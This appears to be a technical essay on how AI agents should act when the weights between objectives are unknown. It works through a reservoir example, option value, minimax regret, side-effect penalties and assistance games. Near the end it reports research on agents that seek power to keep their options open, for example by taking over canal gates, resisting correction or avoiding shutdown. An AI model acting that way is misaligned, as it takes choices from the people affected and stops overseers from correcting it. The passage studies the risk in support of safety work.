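Kreps's formula contains no probabilities. We can add them by writing each term as a probability times a utility, but any set of positive probabilities will work if we adjust the utilities to compensate. Suppose the designer gives each of the two weights a probability of 50%. Someone else gives the electricity-heavy weight a probability of only 10%, but multiplies every score under it by 5 and every score under the other weight by 5/9. They both value every menu the same, with {A, B} at 9 and {C} at 6, for example. So we can't tell from their rankings which of them thinks the electricity-heavy weight is likely and which thinks it is unlikely but important.

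The problem remains when menus can contain lotteries, as in a 2001 extension of Kreps's model by Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, calls this problem the fundamental indeterminacy of these models.

A designer who already has a ranking of menus can ignore this, because the products of probability and utility are all she needs to decide what to train. Most engineers are in the opposite position. They have probabilities, perhaps from a survey, and a list of trade-offs, and they have to multiply the two to get a ranking. The result depends on the scale they use for each trade-off. The previous section showed this by fixing the weight on irrigation at 1. Fixing the weight on electricity at 1 instead changes the answer again:

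| Weights for the two trade-offs | A | B | C | Best early commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 5 | 5 | 6 | C |
| (1, 1/9) and (1, 9) | 10 | 45.6 | 33.3 | B |
| (9, 1) and (1/9, 1) | 45.6 | 10 | 33.3 | A |

Every row contains the same two trade-offs, each with a 50% chance, and only the scale differs. In the second row, the irrigation-heavy trade-off counts nine times as much as in the first. This affects the choice of policy in the same way as keeping the first row's scale and raising the chance of that trade-off from 50% to 90%.

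### Recovering the probabilities

Sadowski uses public events to separate probabilities from stakes. His example is a retailer who signs a supply contract today without knowing tomorrow's demand. Only the retailer will see the demand, so the contract can't depend on it. But the contract can let her choose from a set of quantities that depends on an index of consumer confidence.

The same method would work at the reservoir with a drought index. Suppose dry and wet years are equally likely, and the chooser is more likely to put irrigation first in a dry year. We could offer her small improvements to her menu that help only if she puts irrigation first. If an improvement of three units in wet years is worth the same to her as one unit in dry years, she must think she is three times as likely to put irrigation first in a dry year as in a wet one. The stakes are the same on both sides of the comparison,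 so they cancel out. If a similar test shows that she thinks she is a third as likely to put electricity first in a dry year as in a wet one, the only probabilities of putting irrigation first that fit both ratios are 75% in dry years and 25% in wet ones.

This fails if the index is unrelated to her tastes, and it needs more distinct public states when there are more tastes. It also assumes that the public state affects only how likely each taste is. A drought might instead produce the same answers by making irrigation matter more to people who already put it first. Sadowski proves that choices between such contracts can never contradict the assumption, but they can't confirm it either.

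Ahn and Sarver use people's later choices to infer how likely each taste is. If the chooser picks A in half of all seasons and B in the other half, the two tastes are equally likely. Her earlier ranking of menus then shows how much each taste counts relative to the other. With trade-offs of 0.9 and 0.1, she will prefer C as an early commitment only if neither taste counts more than 5/3 times as much as the other. If she prefers B, the taste for irrigation must count more than 5/3 times as much as the other taste.

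Their method requires the two kinds of choice to match. She must sometimes choose any option that makes a menu more attractive, and any option she sometimes chooses, other than to break a tie, must make the menu more attractive. When only the first condition holds, they interpret the later choices as evidence of tastes that she didn't foresee. A designer might place no value on including D and later find that users keep choosing it. The choice frequencies would show how common that taste is, but not how much D matters to those users.

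This makes the method more useful for a service with thousands of users than for one dam. Ahn and Sarver also concede that observing a person repeatedly may change her ranking of menus, because once an unforeseen taste has appeared, she knows about it.

### Choosing a common scale

Engineers without such data need a convention, usually that the weights add up to 1, but the result then depends on the units. Suppose they start measuring irrigation in units a tenth of the size, so that B becomes (0, 100) and C becomes (6, 60). They convert both trade-offs to the new units and rescale the weights to add up to 1 again. The expected scores are now 7.6 for A, 24.2 for B and 19.1 for C, so the recommendation changes from C to B.

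Another convention gives each possible user a score of 0 for their worst policy and 1 for their best. This removes the dependence on units, but makes the answer depend on which policies are on the list. For users at 0.9 and 0.1, C has the highest average, at 0.625 against 0.5 for A and B. Adding a policy worth (0, −10), which produces no electricity and damages the fields, changes the averages to 0.78 for A, 0.77 for C and 0.6 for B. A now ranks first, even though nobody would choose the added policy.

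The engineers could exclude dominated policies before rescaling, but they would still be assuming that every possible user has the same amount at stake. A user at w = 0.5 scores A at 5 and C at 6, so the choice hardly matters to them, while a user at w = 0.9 scores A at 9 and C at 6. If both users are equally likely, A has the higher average on the original scores, 7 to 6. Rescaling each user's scores to run from 0 to 1 makes the first user's one-point difference span the whole range, and C then has the higher average, 0.81 to 0.5.

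Money is a third candidate. Ahn and Sarver mention the economist Pablo Schenone's proposal to identify probabilities by assuming that money is worth the same whatever the person's taste turns out to be. That assumption is reasonable when the weights are prices, but much less so when they belong to different people, since the same sum may matter a lot to a smallholder and very little to a power company.

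Under any of these conventions, the engineers must still judge how much is at stake for each possible user, but they can check how much their answer depends on that judgement. In the 0.9-or-0.1 case, if they are confident that the stakes stay within the 5/3 limit given above, they can choose C without a more exact scale.

### Preferences that break the conditions

The objection also assumes that coherent people meet all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Some reasonable goals don't.

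Suppose the chooser wants as much electricity as possible, provided that irrigation averages at least 1. She prefers B to A because A breaks this rule. If she mixes each half and half with C, the mixture with A averages (8, 3) and the mixture with B averages (3, 8). Both mixtures satisfy the rule and the one with A gives more electricity, so her preference reverses, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar example, and another in which a constraint of this kind violates continuity.

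Such a chooser may also need a policy that randomises. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* notes that every problem with a scalar reward has a best policy that doesn't randomise, but that a constrained problem may not have one. The mixture of A and C described earlier, which suits this chooser, is an example of a policy that randomises.

The violation comes from the chooser applying her rule to an average over runs. If she instead wants at least 1 unit of irrigation in every run, and puts a large but finite penalty on each failure, she satisfies independence and continuity. She is then scoring each run before averaging, which is the form given by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) treats scoring in this order as important for preferences about risk and fairness.

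Her preferences violate continuity if she would not accept even a tiny chance of failure in return for more electricity. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study goals of this type, in which one outcome is so bad that any increase in its probability outweighs every other consideration. Building on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner, they show that someone who meets the other conditions still maximises expected utility, but the utility is a list of numbers compared in order of priority. In the simplest case, the agent first minimises the probability of disaster and uses the reward only to choose between equally safe policies.

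These preferences don't fit a single scalar reward, but an engineer who knows them on the first day still has no reason to wait.

### Unknown preferences and missing preferences

The completeness axiom is different because someone whose preferences violate it may have no trade-off for the engineers to write down. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting that every goal can be expressed as a single scalar reward means denying that two options can be incomparable.

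Having no preference is different from being indifferent. If a council is exactly indifferent between A and C, raising A's electricity from 10 to 10.1 should make it choose A, but if it has no view on how to trade irrigation against electricity, that small improvement won't settle the choice. Having no preference is also different from the engineers being uncertain about a view the council has already settled, which they can learn by asking.

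In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) train from human comparisons in which an expert can prefer either of two runs, call them equivalent or call them incomparable. The usual practice is to discard "incomparable" answers as failures by the expert. Drago, Mussi and colleagues instead treat them as information about where the objectives conflict, citing the economist Robert Aumann's 1962 argument that a rational person need not be able to rank every pair of options.

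Without completeness, a list of utilities replaces the single utility, and the person prefers one option to another only when it is better on every utility in the list. At the reservoir, the list could contain one utility for each weight the council considers reasonable. If these weights run from 0.65 to 0.9, the council prefers A to C, even though it has no exact weight. If they run from 0.5 to 0.9, it has no preference between the two.

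Learning such a list is harder than learning one utility function. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that handles all four answers sensibly can have a convex training loss, so an optimiser may get stuck at a poor solution. They also assume that every "incomparable" answer reflects a real conflict, but an expert might give that answer because the question was unclear.

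The value-of-information calculation applies to waiting if the council's preference exists but is unknown. If the council has no preference yet, there are no true weights to learn, and waiting can only give it time to form a view. The engineers could assign probabilities to the views it might form and value the menu with Kreps's formula. But they would be assuming that satisfying the later view counts as a success by today's standards, which the formula can't establish.

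Incomplete preferences also create a risk for agents that people can keep adjusting. A council with no preference between C and A might switch from C to A. A year later, with no preference between A and a worn-out version of C worth (5.5, 5.5), it might switch to the worn-out version. Neither switch goes against its preferences, but the council ends up with something worse than C on both objectives. It can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up, provided somebody keeps a record of those options.

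### Choosing without probabilities

Sometimes the engineers know which weights are possible but can't defend any probabilities for them. One cautious rule, maximin, is to choose the policy with the highest worst-case score. Another, minimax regret, is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. A policy's regret at weight w is V*(w), the best score available at w, minus the policy's own score there.

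If w could be anything from 0 to 1, both rules pick C, whose score is always 6 and whose regret never exceeds 4. They disagree if w lies between 0.5 and 1:

| Policy | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 2 |

Maximin still picks C, because A would score only 5 if w were 0.5. But C would score 6 at that weight, only 1 point more than A, and would score 4 points less than A if w were 1, so minimax regret picks A. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) prefer minimax regret because it penalises a policy only when another policy would have done better under the same reward.

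Randomising can reduce the largest regret further. Following A in 80% of runs and C in the rest lowers it to an average of 0.8, which occurs at both ends of the range. According to *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012), one can always build a minimax-regret policy by mixing policies that are each best for some possible reward, but finding the right mixture is NP-hard, so there is no known efficient method for large problems.

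Regan and Boutilier also use regret to decide what to ask the user. In their tests, the agent knew only an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each action in each state. It asked whether a particular reward was above the midpoint of its range, focusing on the rewards that mattered most to the policies it was considering. On 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, even though the remaining ranges still had 67.8% of their original total width.

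This counts against the one-scalar objection, because the agent found the best policy while most of the reward function was still vague. It also weakens the case for deferral, because the engineers could ask such questions before training.

Some evidence suggests that regret is also useful for training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies agents that learn a proxy goal, which matches the intended goal in most training situations but not in some new ones. Methods that train for minimax regret were more robust to this than a standard method that maximises the expected score, though they sometimes still failed. The uncertainty in that study was about which situations the agent would meet, so the result only indirectly supports using the rule when the weights are unknown.

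Minimax regret also depends on how the weights are scaled. If the possible weights are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the largest regret is 3 for C and 8 for A and B, so the rule picks C. If the same trade-offs are written as (1, 1/9) and (1, 9), the largest regret is 8.9 for B, 30 for C and 80 for A, so the rule picks B. The rule doesn't require probabilities, but the engineers still have to compare the losses of people with different priorities.

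### When free information is unwelcome

A preference for longer menus doesn't show whether someone is averaging over her future tastes or preparing for the worst. In *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, Gorno and Natenzon (2018) show that if adding options never makes a menu worse in someone's view, she ranks menus as if she expected to have the least favourable taste and to choose the best option for it.

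When the number of options is finite, the same ranking of menus can always be represented as a worst case over tastes. The construction uses one invented taste for each menu M. Under that taste, every option in M is worth exactly the value of M, and every other option is worth as much as the full list. Any menu with an option outside M is then worth as much as the full list, while M and its subsets are worth only the value of M. The worst taste for a given menu is therefore the one invented for it, and that taste gives the menu its correct value. These tastes needn't correspond to anything the person thinks. Since the same ranking can fit both an average and a worst case, Kreps's formula doesn't prove that a designer is averaging.

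Some people between these extremes consider several probability distributions and judge each option by its lowest expected value. *Maxmin Expected Utility on a Subjective State Space* (Cerreia-Vioglio, 2009) derives a rule of this kind for menus of lotteries. Someone who follows this rule may prefer not to receive free information.

Suppose the engineers know that 70% of councils like this one put w at 0.9 and the rest put it at 0.1. The mean is 0.66, so A has an expected value of 6.6 and beats C. Someone then offers to tell them for free which of two equally common parties controls the council. The engineers don't know how the parties differ. The share of councils with w = 0.9 could be anywhere from 50% to 90% in either party, as long as the two shares average 70%.

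Whichever party they hear about, the share could be as low as 50%. That makes A's lowest expected score 5, so they switch to C and get 6. They know before asking that either answer will make them switch, so by their own rule the free answer leaves them 0.6 worse off, and they would give up some of their score to avoid hearing it. Good's theorem doesn't apply because it assumes the agent updates a single probability distribution.

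The engineers could avoid the loss by deciding on A in advance and ignoring the answer, which amounts to committing early. If they leave the choice to a later chooser who judges by the worst case and is certain to know which party is in power, they should expect 6 instead of 6.6, before counting the cost of training a second policy.

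## Acting before the weights are known

So far, A, B and C have stayed available however long the choice took. In practice, the agent has to act during the wait, and its actions can remove options. Suppose the engineers have stored A, B and C, and the council will announce w in June. Someone still has to run the dam from March until the announcement, and an agent that generates electricity all spring may empty the reservoir by June. If the council then puts irrigation first, B will have no water to release, even though the engineers can load it in seconds.

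Deferral therefore depends on having stored policies and on the world staying in a state where they still work. Training supplies the policies, but the state depends on the prefix policy, which is what the agent does before it learns the true weights. The values in a coverage set also hold only for a particular starting state. B is worth (0, 10) from a full reservoir but might be worth (0, 4) from a half-full one, and a different policy might then be best for the same council.

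### The value of holding off

Economists studied this problem in the 1970s in the context of wild rivers and forests. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can reduce its expected net benefits, which is a reason to restrict it. Claude Henry published a closely related result the same year.

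Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version. A planner can develop a tract of land now or leave it alone. She can't undo development. Before the second period, she will learn what the land is worth in each condition. If she has already developed it, the news comes too late to matter, but if she has held off, she can still choose. Her quasi-option value is

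E[max(value if kept, value if developed)] − max(E[value if kept], E[value if developed])

where both values are for the second period. By Jensen's inequality, this is never negative. It has the same form as the value of learning the weights, with the added condition that she gets it only by holding off in the first period.

Suppose the reservoir's operator could sell the gates of the irrigation canals. The sale would bring in x points this season and leave only A for next season. The weight w is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, and the council will announce it between the seasons. If the operator keeps the gates, next season is worth 9 with the announcement and 6 without it, so the quasi-option value is 3. If the operator sells them, next season is worth 5 on average.

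An operator who forgets about the announcement compares 5 + x with 6 and sells at any price x above 1, while one who expects it compares 5 + x with 9 and sells only if x is above 4.

At x = 5 the operator should sell, even though the quasi-option value is still 3, because the net benefit of preservation is −1. *Quasi-option value* (1987) traces a dispute in the literature to confusion between these two quantities. Some economists had claimed that quasi-option value could be negative in a model where learning doesn't depend on development, when only the net benefit of preservation could be. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, also separates quasi-option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole. The announcement is worth 2 at x = 2, where it raises the best total from 7 to 9, but nothing at x = 5, because the operator will sell anyway.

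The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, found only a handful of estimates of how much the value of waiting matters in real decisions. A 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica concluded that uncertainty justified conserving more forest, but that ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count benefits to other countries, mattered considerably more. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about a polluted lake in Iowa, the respondents' implied price for giving up a year of learning was more than 75% of what they would pay for cleaner water.

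### Keeping options open can take work

The economic results don't quite support the conclusion that an agent should do as little as possible until it knows the weights. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) explain in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the 1974 papers covered all-or-nothing investments and benefits that rise linearly. In those cases, the prospect of learning favours delaying an irreversible investment, even at some cost.

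The result holds less reliably when the planner can choose how much to invest. In an example from the economist Larry Epstein, a firm buys capital before it knows the price of its product and hires labour afterwards. The prospect of learning the price can lead it to buy either more capital or less, depending partly on how easily labour can replace capital. Narain and colleagues therefore measure caution by how close the first choice is to the one that leaves the most flexibility later, which may not be the smallest investment. They conclude that the real exceptions are unusual and probably don't matter much in practice.

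Sometimes an AI agent has to act to keep the most options open. For example, if nobody clears the silt from the canals this spring, B will stop working, no matter what other actions the agent avoids.

### An agent that learns its goal late

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, model an agent in this position. The agent starts with a probability distribution over reward functions. At some random time t, a person announces the true one. Nothing the agent does affects when the announcement comes, and it learns nothing about the reward before then. (Games with continuing communication drop this last assumption.)

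For example, an Uber driver without a passenger can go to a spot within easy reach of many likely passengers, and an empty restaurant can prepare for a range of likely orders.

After the announcement, the agent should simply follow the best policy for the reward it has been given. The open question is which prefix policy to use until then. Theorem 2.7 in the paper shows that the expected return of a prefix policy, multiplied by 1 − γ, is

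(1 − γ) E[R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗR̄(sₜ)] + E[γᵗ⁺¹ POWER(sₜ)]

R̄(s) is the reward in state s averaged over the possible reward functions, and sₜ is the state the agent is in when it hears the announcement. POWER measures how well the agent could do from there, on average, once it knows its goal:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) E[V*_R(s) − R(s)]

Here V*_R(s) is the largest discounted return the agent can get from s if the reward function is R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change what it earns there. The factor in front converts the total to a rate per step, so a state has a POWER of 0.9 if the agent could earn 0.9 at every later step whichever reward function it was given.

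The proof splits each run at the announcement. The agent behaves the same way before the announcement whatever the true reward is, so the average reward R̄ can stand in for the true one. After the announcement, the agent does as well as possible for each reward function. The rest of the proof averages those best results and rearranges terms.

If the possible rewards are weighted sums of the same objectives, R̄ is the reward at the mean weights. The first part of the formula therefore scores the agent as if it had committed early to those weights. The second part is the average of the best scores, E[V*(w)], from the state the agent has reached. A good prefix policy may accept a lower first part to raise the second.

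The balance between average reward and POWER depends on when the weights are announced and on the environment. In the limit, as the announcement moves further into the future, the agent can't do better than maximise the average reward. It should also maximise the average reward if every state has the same POWER, as when it can freely undo any step. If every state has the same average reward, only POWER matters.

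### A constant chance of hearing

In general, an agent that doesn't know its goal may have to base each action on its whole history, and the resulting planning problem can be very hard. Theorem 2.9 identifies a much easier case. If the agent has the same probability p of hearing the announcement at every step, it can treat the waiting period as an ordinary Markov decision process with reward

R′(s) = (1 − p) R̄(s) + p E[V*_R(s)]

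and discount factor (1 − p)γ. The agent collects the average reward while it doesn't know the goal, plus a share of what the state would be worth if the announcement came there. The best prefix policy then depends only on the present state. Turner and colleagues suggest this model for designers who know only the average delay, in which case p is 1 divided by that average.

A model whose state doesn't include the time left until the weights are known suits a fluctuating preference better than an election. An election's date is known in advance, so the agent should take bigger risks with its options years ahead than the night before, if it has time to repair the damage.

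The formula also shows how stored policies can help before anyone chooses between them. To calculate R′, the engineers need V*_R(s) for every plausible set of weights and every state the agent might reach. They can estimate these values with a value function that takes the weights as an input, but not with a list of policies tested only from a full reservoir.

### Three rooms off a hallway

Suppose an agent stands in a hallway with three rooms off it. It gets no reward in the hallway and cannot leave a room once it enters. Each step gives a reward of w in room A, 1 − w in room B and 0.6 in room C, which is a tenth of the score of the reservoir policy with the same letter. As before, w is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.95.

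An agent that enters C at once gets 0.6/(1 − 0.95) = 12 in total. A and B are each worth 10 on average. An agent that knows w can enter the right room and get 0.9/(1 − 0.95) = 18.

Now suppose the agent waits. It earns 0 for this step, then hears the true w with probability p. If it hears nothing, it is back where it started. The value H of waiting until it hears therefore satisfies

H = 0.95 × (18p + (1 − p)H), so H = 17.1p / (0.05 + 0.95p)

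This is above 12 only if p is above about 0.105, and Theorem 2.9 gives the same threshold.

| Chance of learning w at each step | Value of waiting | Best first move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.8 | Enter C |
| 0.10 | 11.8 | Enter C |
| 0.20 | 14.3 | Wait |
| 0.50 | 16.3 | Wait |

In terms of Theorem 2.7, the hallway has a POWER of 0.9, compared with 0.6 for C and 0.5 for A and B, even though standing there gives the least reward.

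The threshold moves if the details change:

- With B locked, an agent that learns w is 0.1 has to settle for C. It then expects 0.75 per step after the announcement instead of 0.9, and waiting pays only if p is above 0.21.
- If the hallway paid 0.3 per step, waiting would pay whenever p was above about 0.053.
- With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold falls to about 0.02, because a patient agent loses less by starting late.

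If the agent could leave C without penalty, it would have no reason to wait in the hallway. It could earn 0.6 in C until it learned the weights, then move. Many real steps fall between these extremes, since people can reverse them but incur some penalty. At p = 0.2, the agent should enter C immediately if the penalty for leaving later is less than about 3.2 points. If the penalty is higher, it should wait in the hallway.

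Uncertainty about when the weights will be announced can justify a longer wait. If the agent knows the exact date, it should wait at most seven steps. If the announcement has the same chance of coming at every step, the agent should wait even when the average delay is nine steps. This is because, with discounting, an announcement that comes a few steps early gains more than one that comes equally late loses.

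### Why a coverage set leaves out waiting

An agent that knows w should walk straight into the best room for that w. Waiting is therefore never the best policy for a known w, and every policy in the coverage set leaves the hallway on the first step.

A standard algorithm would therefore discard any policy that waits. Staying in the hallway forever is worth (0, 0), which all three rooms dominate. Waiting five steps and then entering A is worth less than entering A immediately. Even the full Pareto front contains no policy that waits. Yet for an agent that can't yet choose between A and B, waiting is worth 16.3 at p = 0.5, while the best policy in the front is worth only 12.

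Training for more values of w wouldn't help. A preference-conditioned policy has the same gap if it always received the weights during training, because its input must be particular weights and can't express uncertainty about them. Given the mean, 0.5, it goes into C and shuts itself in. The engineers could hide the weights at the start of each training run and reveal them at a random later step, or train a separate prefix policy with the reward R′. A count of the policies in the coverage set doesn't include the work either option requires.

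An agent without probabilities for the weights could use minimax regret, but it too would have to compare whole plans, including plans that begin by waiting.

### Penalising changes in what the agent can do

Turner and colleagues used their model to test an existing method, attainable utility preservation, or AUP. It is meant for designers who have written an imperfect reward and may correct it later. The agent gets that reward minus a penalty for changing its own ability to pursue other goals, called auxiliary goals:

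task reward − λ × average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the agent could get on auxiliary goal i by taking action a in state s and then pursuing that goal as well as possible. ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Turner reports that the agent behaves conservatively even when the auxiliary goals are random and carry no information about what the designers want.

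Turner and colleagues compared AUP with an ordinary agent that maximised only the task reward. They used two small gridworlds, in which an agent moves one square at a time towards a goal square. In *Options*, the shortest route pushes a crate into a corner, where it stays for good. In *Damage*, a person paces back and forth across the route and the agent can bump into them. The researchers imagined announcing a different goal after ten steps, and scored each agent on what it had already earned under that goal plus the most it could still earn.

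They drew 1,000 goals by giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1.

| Gridworld | AUP ahead | Mean advantage | Median advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Options* | 78% of goals | 15.59 | 10.27 |
| *Damage* | 49% of goals | 1.22 | −0.03 |

AUP clearly helped in *Options*. In *Damage* it did about as well as the ordinary agent on a typical goal, and its higher mean came from a few large wins. Turner and colleagues don't know why the two results differ. One guess is that a crate stuck in a corner closes off many states, while bumping into a person may have little effect on a random goal.

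They also tested the goal the designers intended, which rewards the agent for reaching the square and penalises the side effect. AUP was ahead by 472 in *Options* and 495 in *Damage*. With the exact opposite goal, it was behind by only 2 and 20 respectively. An agent that can still serve both a goal and its opposite has kept many options open. But the paper acknowledges that AUP's designers built it to pass the first test.

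Testing on random goals also favored AUP, because its 20 auxiliary goals came from the same kind of random draw. At the reservoir, the plausible goals are weighted sums of electricity and irrigation, and protecting those would make more sense than protecting thousands of goals nobody holds. Both gridworlds were also small enough for the researchers to calculate the best policy for every goal, which they couldn't do even in SafeLife, a larger game-like environment.

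The theorems don't show that AUP is the right method. Turner and colleagues derive a reward that resembles AUP's and penalises the agent for lowering its average attainable return relative to a default policy. The penalty is multiplied by p/(1 − p), so it grows as the announcement becomes more likely. But AUP also penalises increases, and the researchers haven't proved that it solves their model under any conditions.

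### Pausing at the last reversible step

AUP subtracts its penalty from the reward, so the agent takes future penalties into account when it plans. It may therefore never start a plan that ends in an irreversible step, even when the early steps are harmless and someone might settle the weights before the agent reaches the last one. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) proposes that the agent should start such plans and stop just before the step that would destroy options.

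They measure the impact of an action by the average loss it causes across the possible reward functions:

Impact(s, a) = E[max(Q_R(s, ∅) − Q_R(s, a), 0)]

The agent then picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) − λ Impact(s, a). Q(s, a) comes from planning for the task reward alone, so the score penalizes only the impact of the next action.

One example is a simulated kitchen with a limited supply of flour. The agent can turn flour into dough, and dough into either cake or avocado toast. One source of information suggests that the user wants cake, and another suggests toast. If the penalty is built into the reward, the agent may have no incentive to make dough, because making cake from it would be penalized for ruling out toast. Under the pausing rule, the agent should make the dough, which both foods need, and then stop. Seven ways of combining the sources were tested. With the two best-balanced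 ones, the agent mostly avoided choosing one food over the other, though it occasionally did nothing.

If the user might also want pasta, which needs flour and can't be made from dough, then making dough destroys an option and the agent should leave the flour alone. So the agent can't use the rule to work out where to stop until somebody decides which preferences are possible. Krasheninnikov and colleagues present this as a trade-off. A distribution that includes more possible goals protects the user better against mistakes in the sources, but leaves the agent with less it can safely do.

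The size of λ also matters. In the hallway, if the agent plans with the mean weights, entering C is worth 12 and waiting one step first is worth 11.4. Whichever weight is true, entering C instead of waiting lowers the best available return from 17.1 to 12, an impact of 5.1. The agent waits if 5.1λ is more than the 0.6 it loses by waiting, so λ has to be above about 0.118. Setting λ to p/(1 − p) makes it wait exactly when p is above 0.105, which is the correct threshold.

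Krasheninnikov and colleagues set λ to 1 in most of their tests. In the hallway example, that setting would make the agent wait however unlikely an announcement was. At p = 0.01, waiting is worth 2.9 and C is worth 12, so the agent would lose about three quarters of the value it could have had. A designer who uses this kind of penalty needs at least a rough idea of when an answer will come.

### What hedging costs

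Even a well-judged hedge loses points if it turns out to be unnecessary. Room C is a hedge because it does tolerably well under both weights, but an agent there loses 6 points compared with one that knew w from the start. An agent that waits gets the best room in the end but earns nothing until then. At p = 0.2 it loses 3.75 points on average, and more if the announcement is late.

In practice, information often arrives gradually, so the agent also has to decide when it has enough to act. Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026), in *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, study a decision maker who can travel to a known reward or an uncertain one while receiving noisy observations of the uncertain one. Delay was often the best choice, especially when the two rewards were hard to tell apart and waiting had little downside.

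They also calculate a point after which more observations can't be worth the wait. If each observation has a standard deviation of σ, then after j of them the next one can raise the expected reward by at most

σ / √(2πj(j + 1))

In one example, σ is 0.5, an observation comes every second and the penalty for waiting is 0.05 per second, so the agent can ignore every observation after the eighth. This bound needs some strong assumptions, including that the penalty for waiting for one more observation is larger than the penalty for travelling to a reward. A council that keeps commissioning surveys about w could still make a similar calculation.

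Wang and colleagues found one case in which the agent does best by heading towards the option that currently looks worse. When observations are clearer from nearby, the agent may approach the uncertain reward to observe it better. An observer who judged the agent's priorities from its first moves would get them wrong.

Doing nothing can also destroy options. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate change, where postponing action avoids unrecoverable spending but allows more irreversible warming. At the reservoir, an agent that holds back water until the council decides could lose the season's crops, or reach the flood season with a full dam.

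This is awkward for AUP and the pausing rule, because both compare each action with doing nothing. If the canals are silting up, doing nothing lowers the agent's future return on irrigation, and the comparison counts that decline as normal. AUP would penalise the agent for preventing it, since clearing the canals changes what the agent can do. Turner and colleagues write that choosing the baseline "remains more of an art than a science".

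The most serious worry is that the agent may protect its own options at people's expense, because POWER measures only what the agent can achieve. It could keep every use of the water possible by taking over the canal gates and releasing none, which would leave the farmers with fewer choices than before. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that maximises its own POWER might prevent people from correcting it, or move so far away that they couldn't easily reach it.

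Their model can't show an agent blocking the announcement, because it assumes that the announcement will arrive whatever the agent does. The modelled agent has no reason to block it anyway, because it is trying to maximise the reward that the person is about to reveal, so hearing it can only help. The danger comes from agents that don't fit the model, such as one that treats its present objective as final. Turner proves that in a range of environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps options open and avoids shutdown. Seeing an agent keep its options open is therefore poor evidence that it is waiting for instructions, since an agent that intended to ignore them might do the same.

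AUP penalizes increases in the agent's abilities as well as decreases, so it would penalize taking over the canal gates. Krasheninnikov and colleagues penalize only decreases, because their concern is the agent losing the ability to pursue a goal, so their rule would let it take the gates without penalty. Turner and colleagues also tried a penalty that rises with gains in ability and falls with losses. It produced the same behaviour as AUP in both gridworlds, which suggests that those environments are too simple to show which kind of penalty restrains an agent better.

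## Assistance games: learning the weights while helping

The agent in Turner and colleagues' model waits for someone to announce the weights and cannot affect when it learns them. A human assistant in that position would ask the council what it wanted, watch what the council did, and meanwhile do any work that was needed regardless of the answer. An assistance game models an agent that can do the same.

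Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the standard version as a Markov decision process with two players, a person and an agent. It differs from the single-player model in having:

- separate sets of actions for the person and the agent, whose choices together affect the next state;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ;
- a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state, both actions and θ;
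- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ together.

The person sees θ at the start and the agent doesn't, though both know the distribution it came from. At each step, both see the state, act, see each other's actions and receive the same reward. In the reservoir example, θ would be w, the weight on electricity, and the reward would be the weighted sum of electricity and irrigation.

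A solution is a pair of policies, one for the person and one for the agent. The person's policy can depend on θ and the history so far, while the agent's can depend only on the history. The best pair has the highest expected total reward. Because the reward is shared, the designers don't need to add a bonus for teaching or asking questions. Players following the best pair will do either whenever it raises the expected total.

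Games in which two players hold private information are usually extremely hard to solve. In this one, θ is the only private information, which lets Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn the game into a POMDP whose hidden state is the world state plus θ. They also prove that at least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the present state and the agent's current probabilities for θ. However, the calculation plans for both players together, and designers can't make the person follow the resulting policy.

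The name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Hadfield-Menell describes a robot that watches someone's morning routine and adopts the reward it infers, so it washes its own face and tries to drink coffee. In an assistance game, the robot would make the coffee while the person washed their face.

### Teaching by example

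An example in the 2016 paper closely resembles the reservoir. A person wants paperclips, with weight θ, and staples, with weight 1 − θ, and every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She first makes two items in any combination. The agent watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If it knew θ, it would make only paperclips when θ was above 5/9, only staples when θ was below 4/9, and 50 of each in between.

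If she makes the items she values most, she will make two staples when θ is 0.49. The agent will conclude that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own items, but the agent can take this as a sign that she wants both. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. In the best pair of policies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92.

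| What the agent has to go on | Expected total reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.5 |
| The person makes what she values most | 69 |
| The person chooses her items to teach | 69.27 |
| The person states θ exactly | 69.28 |

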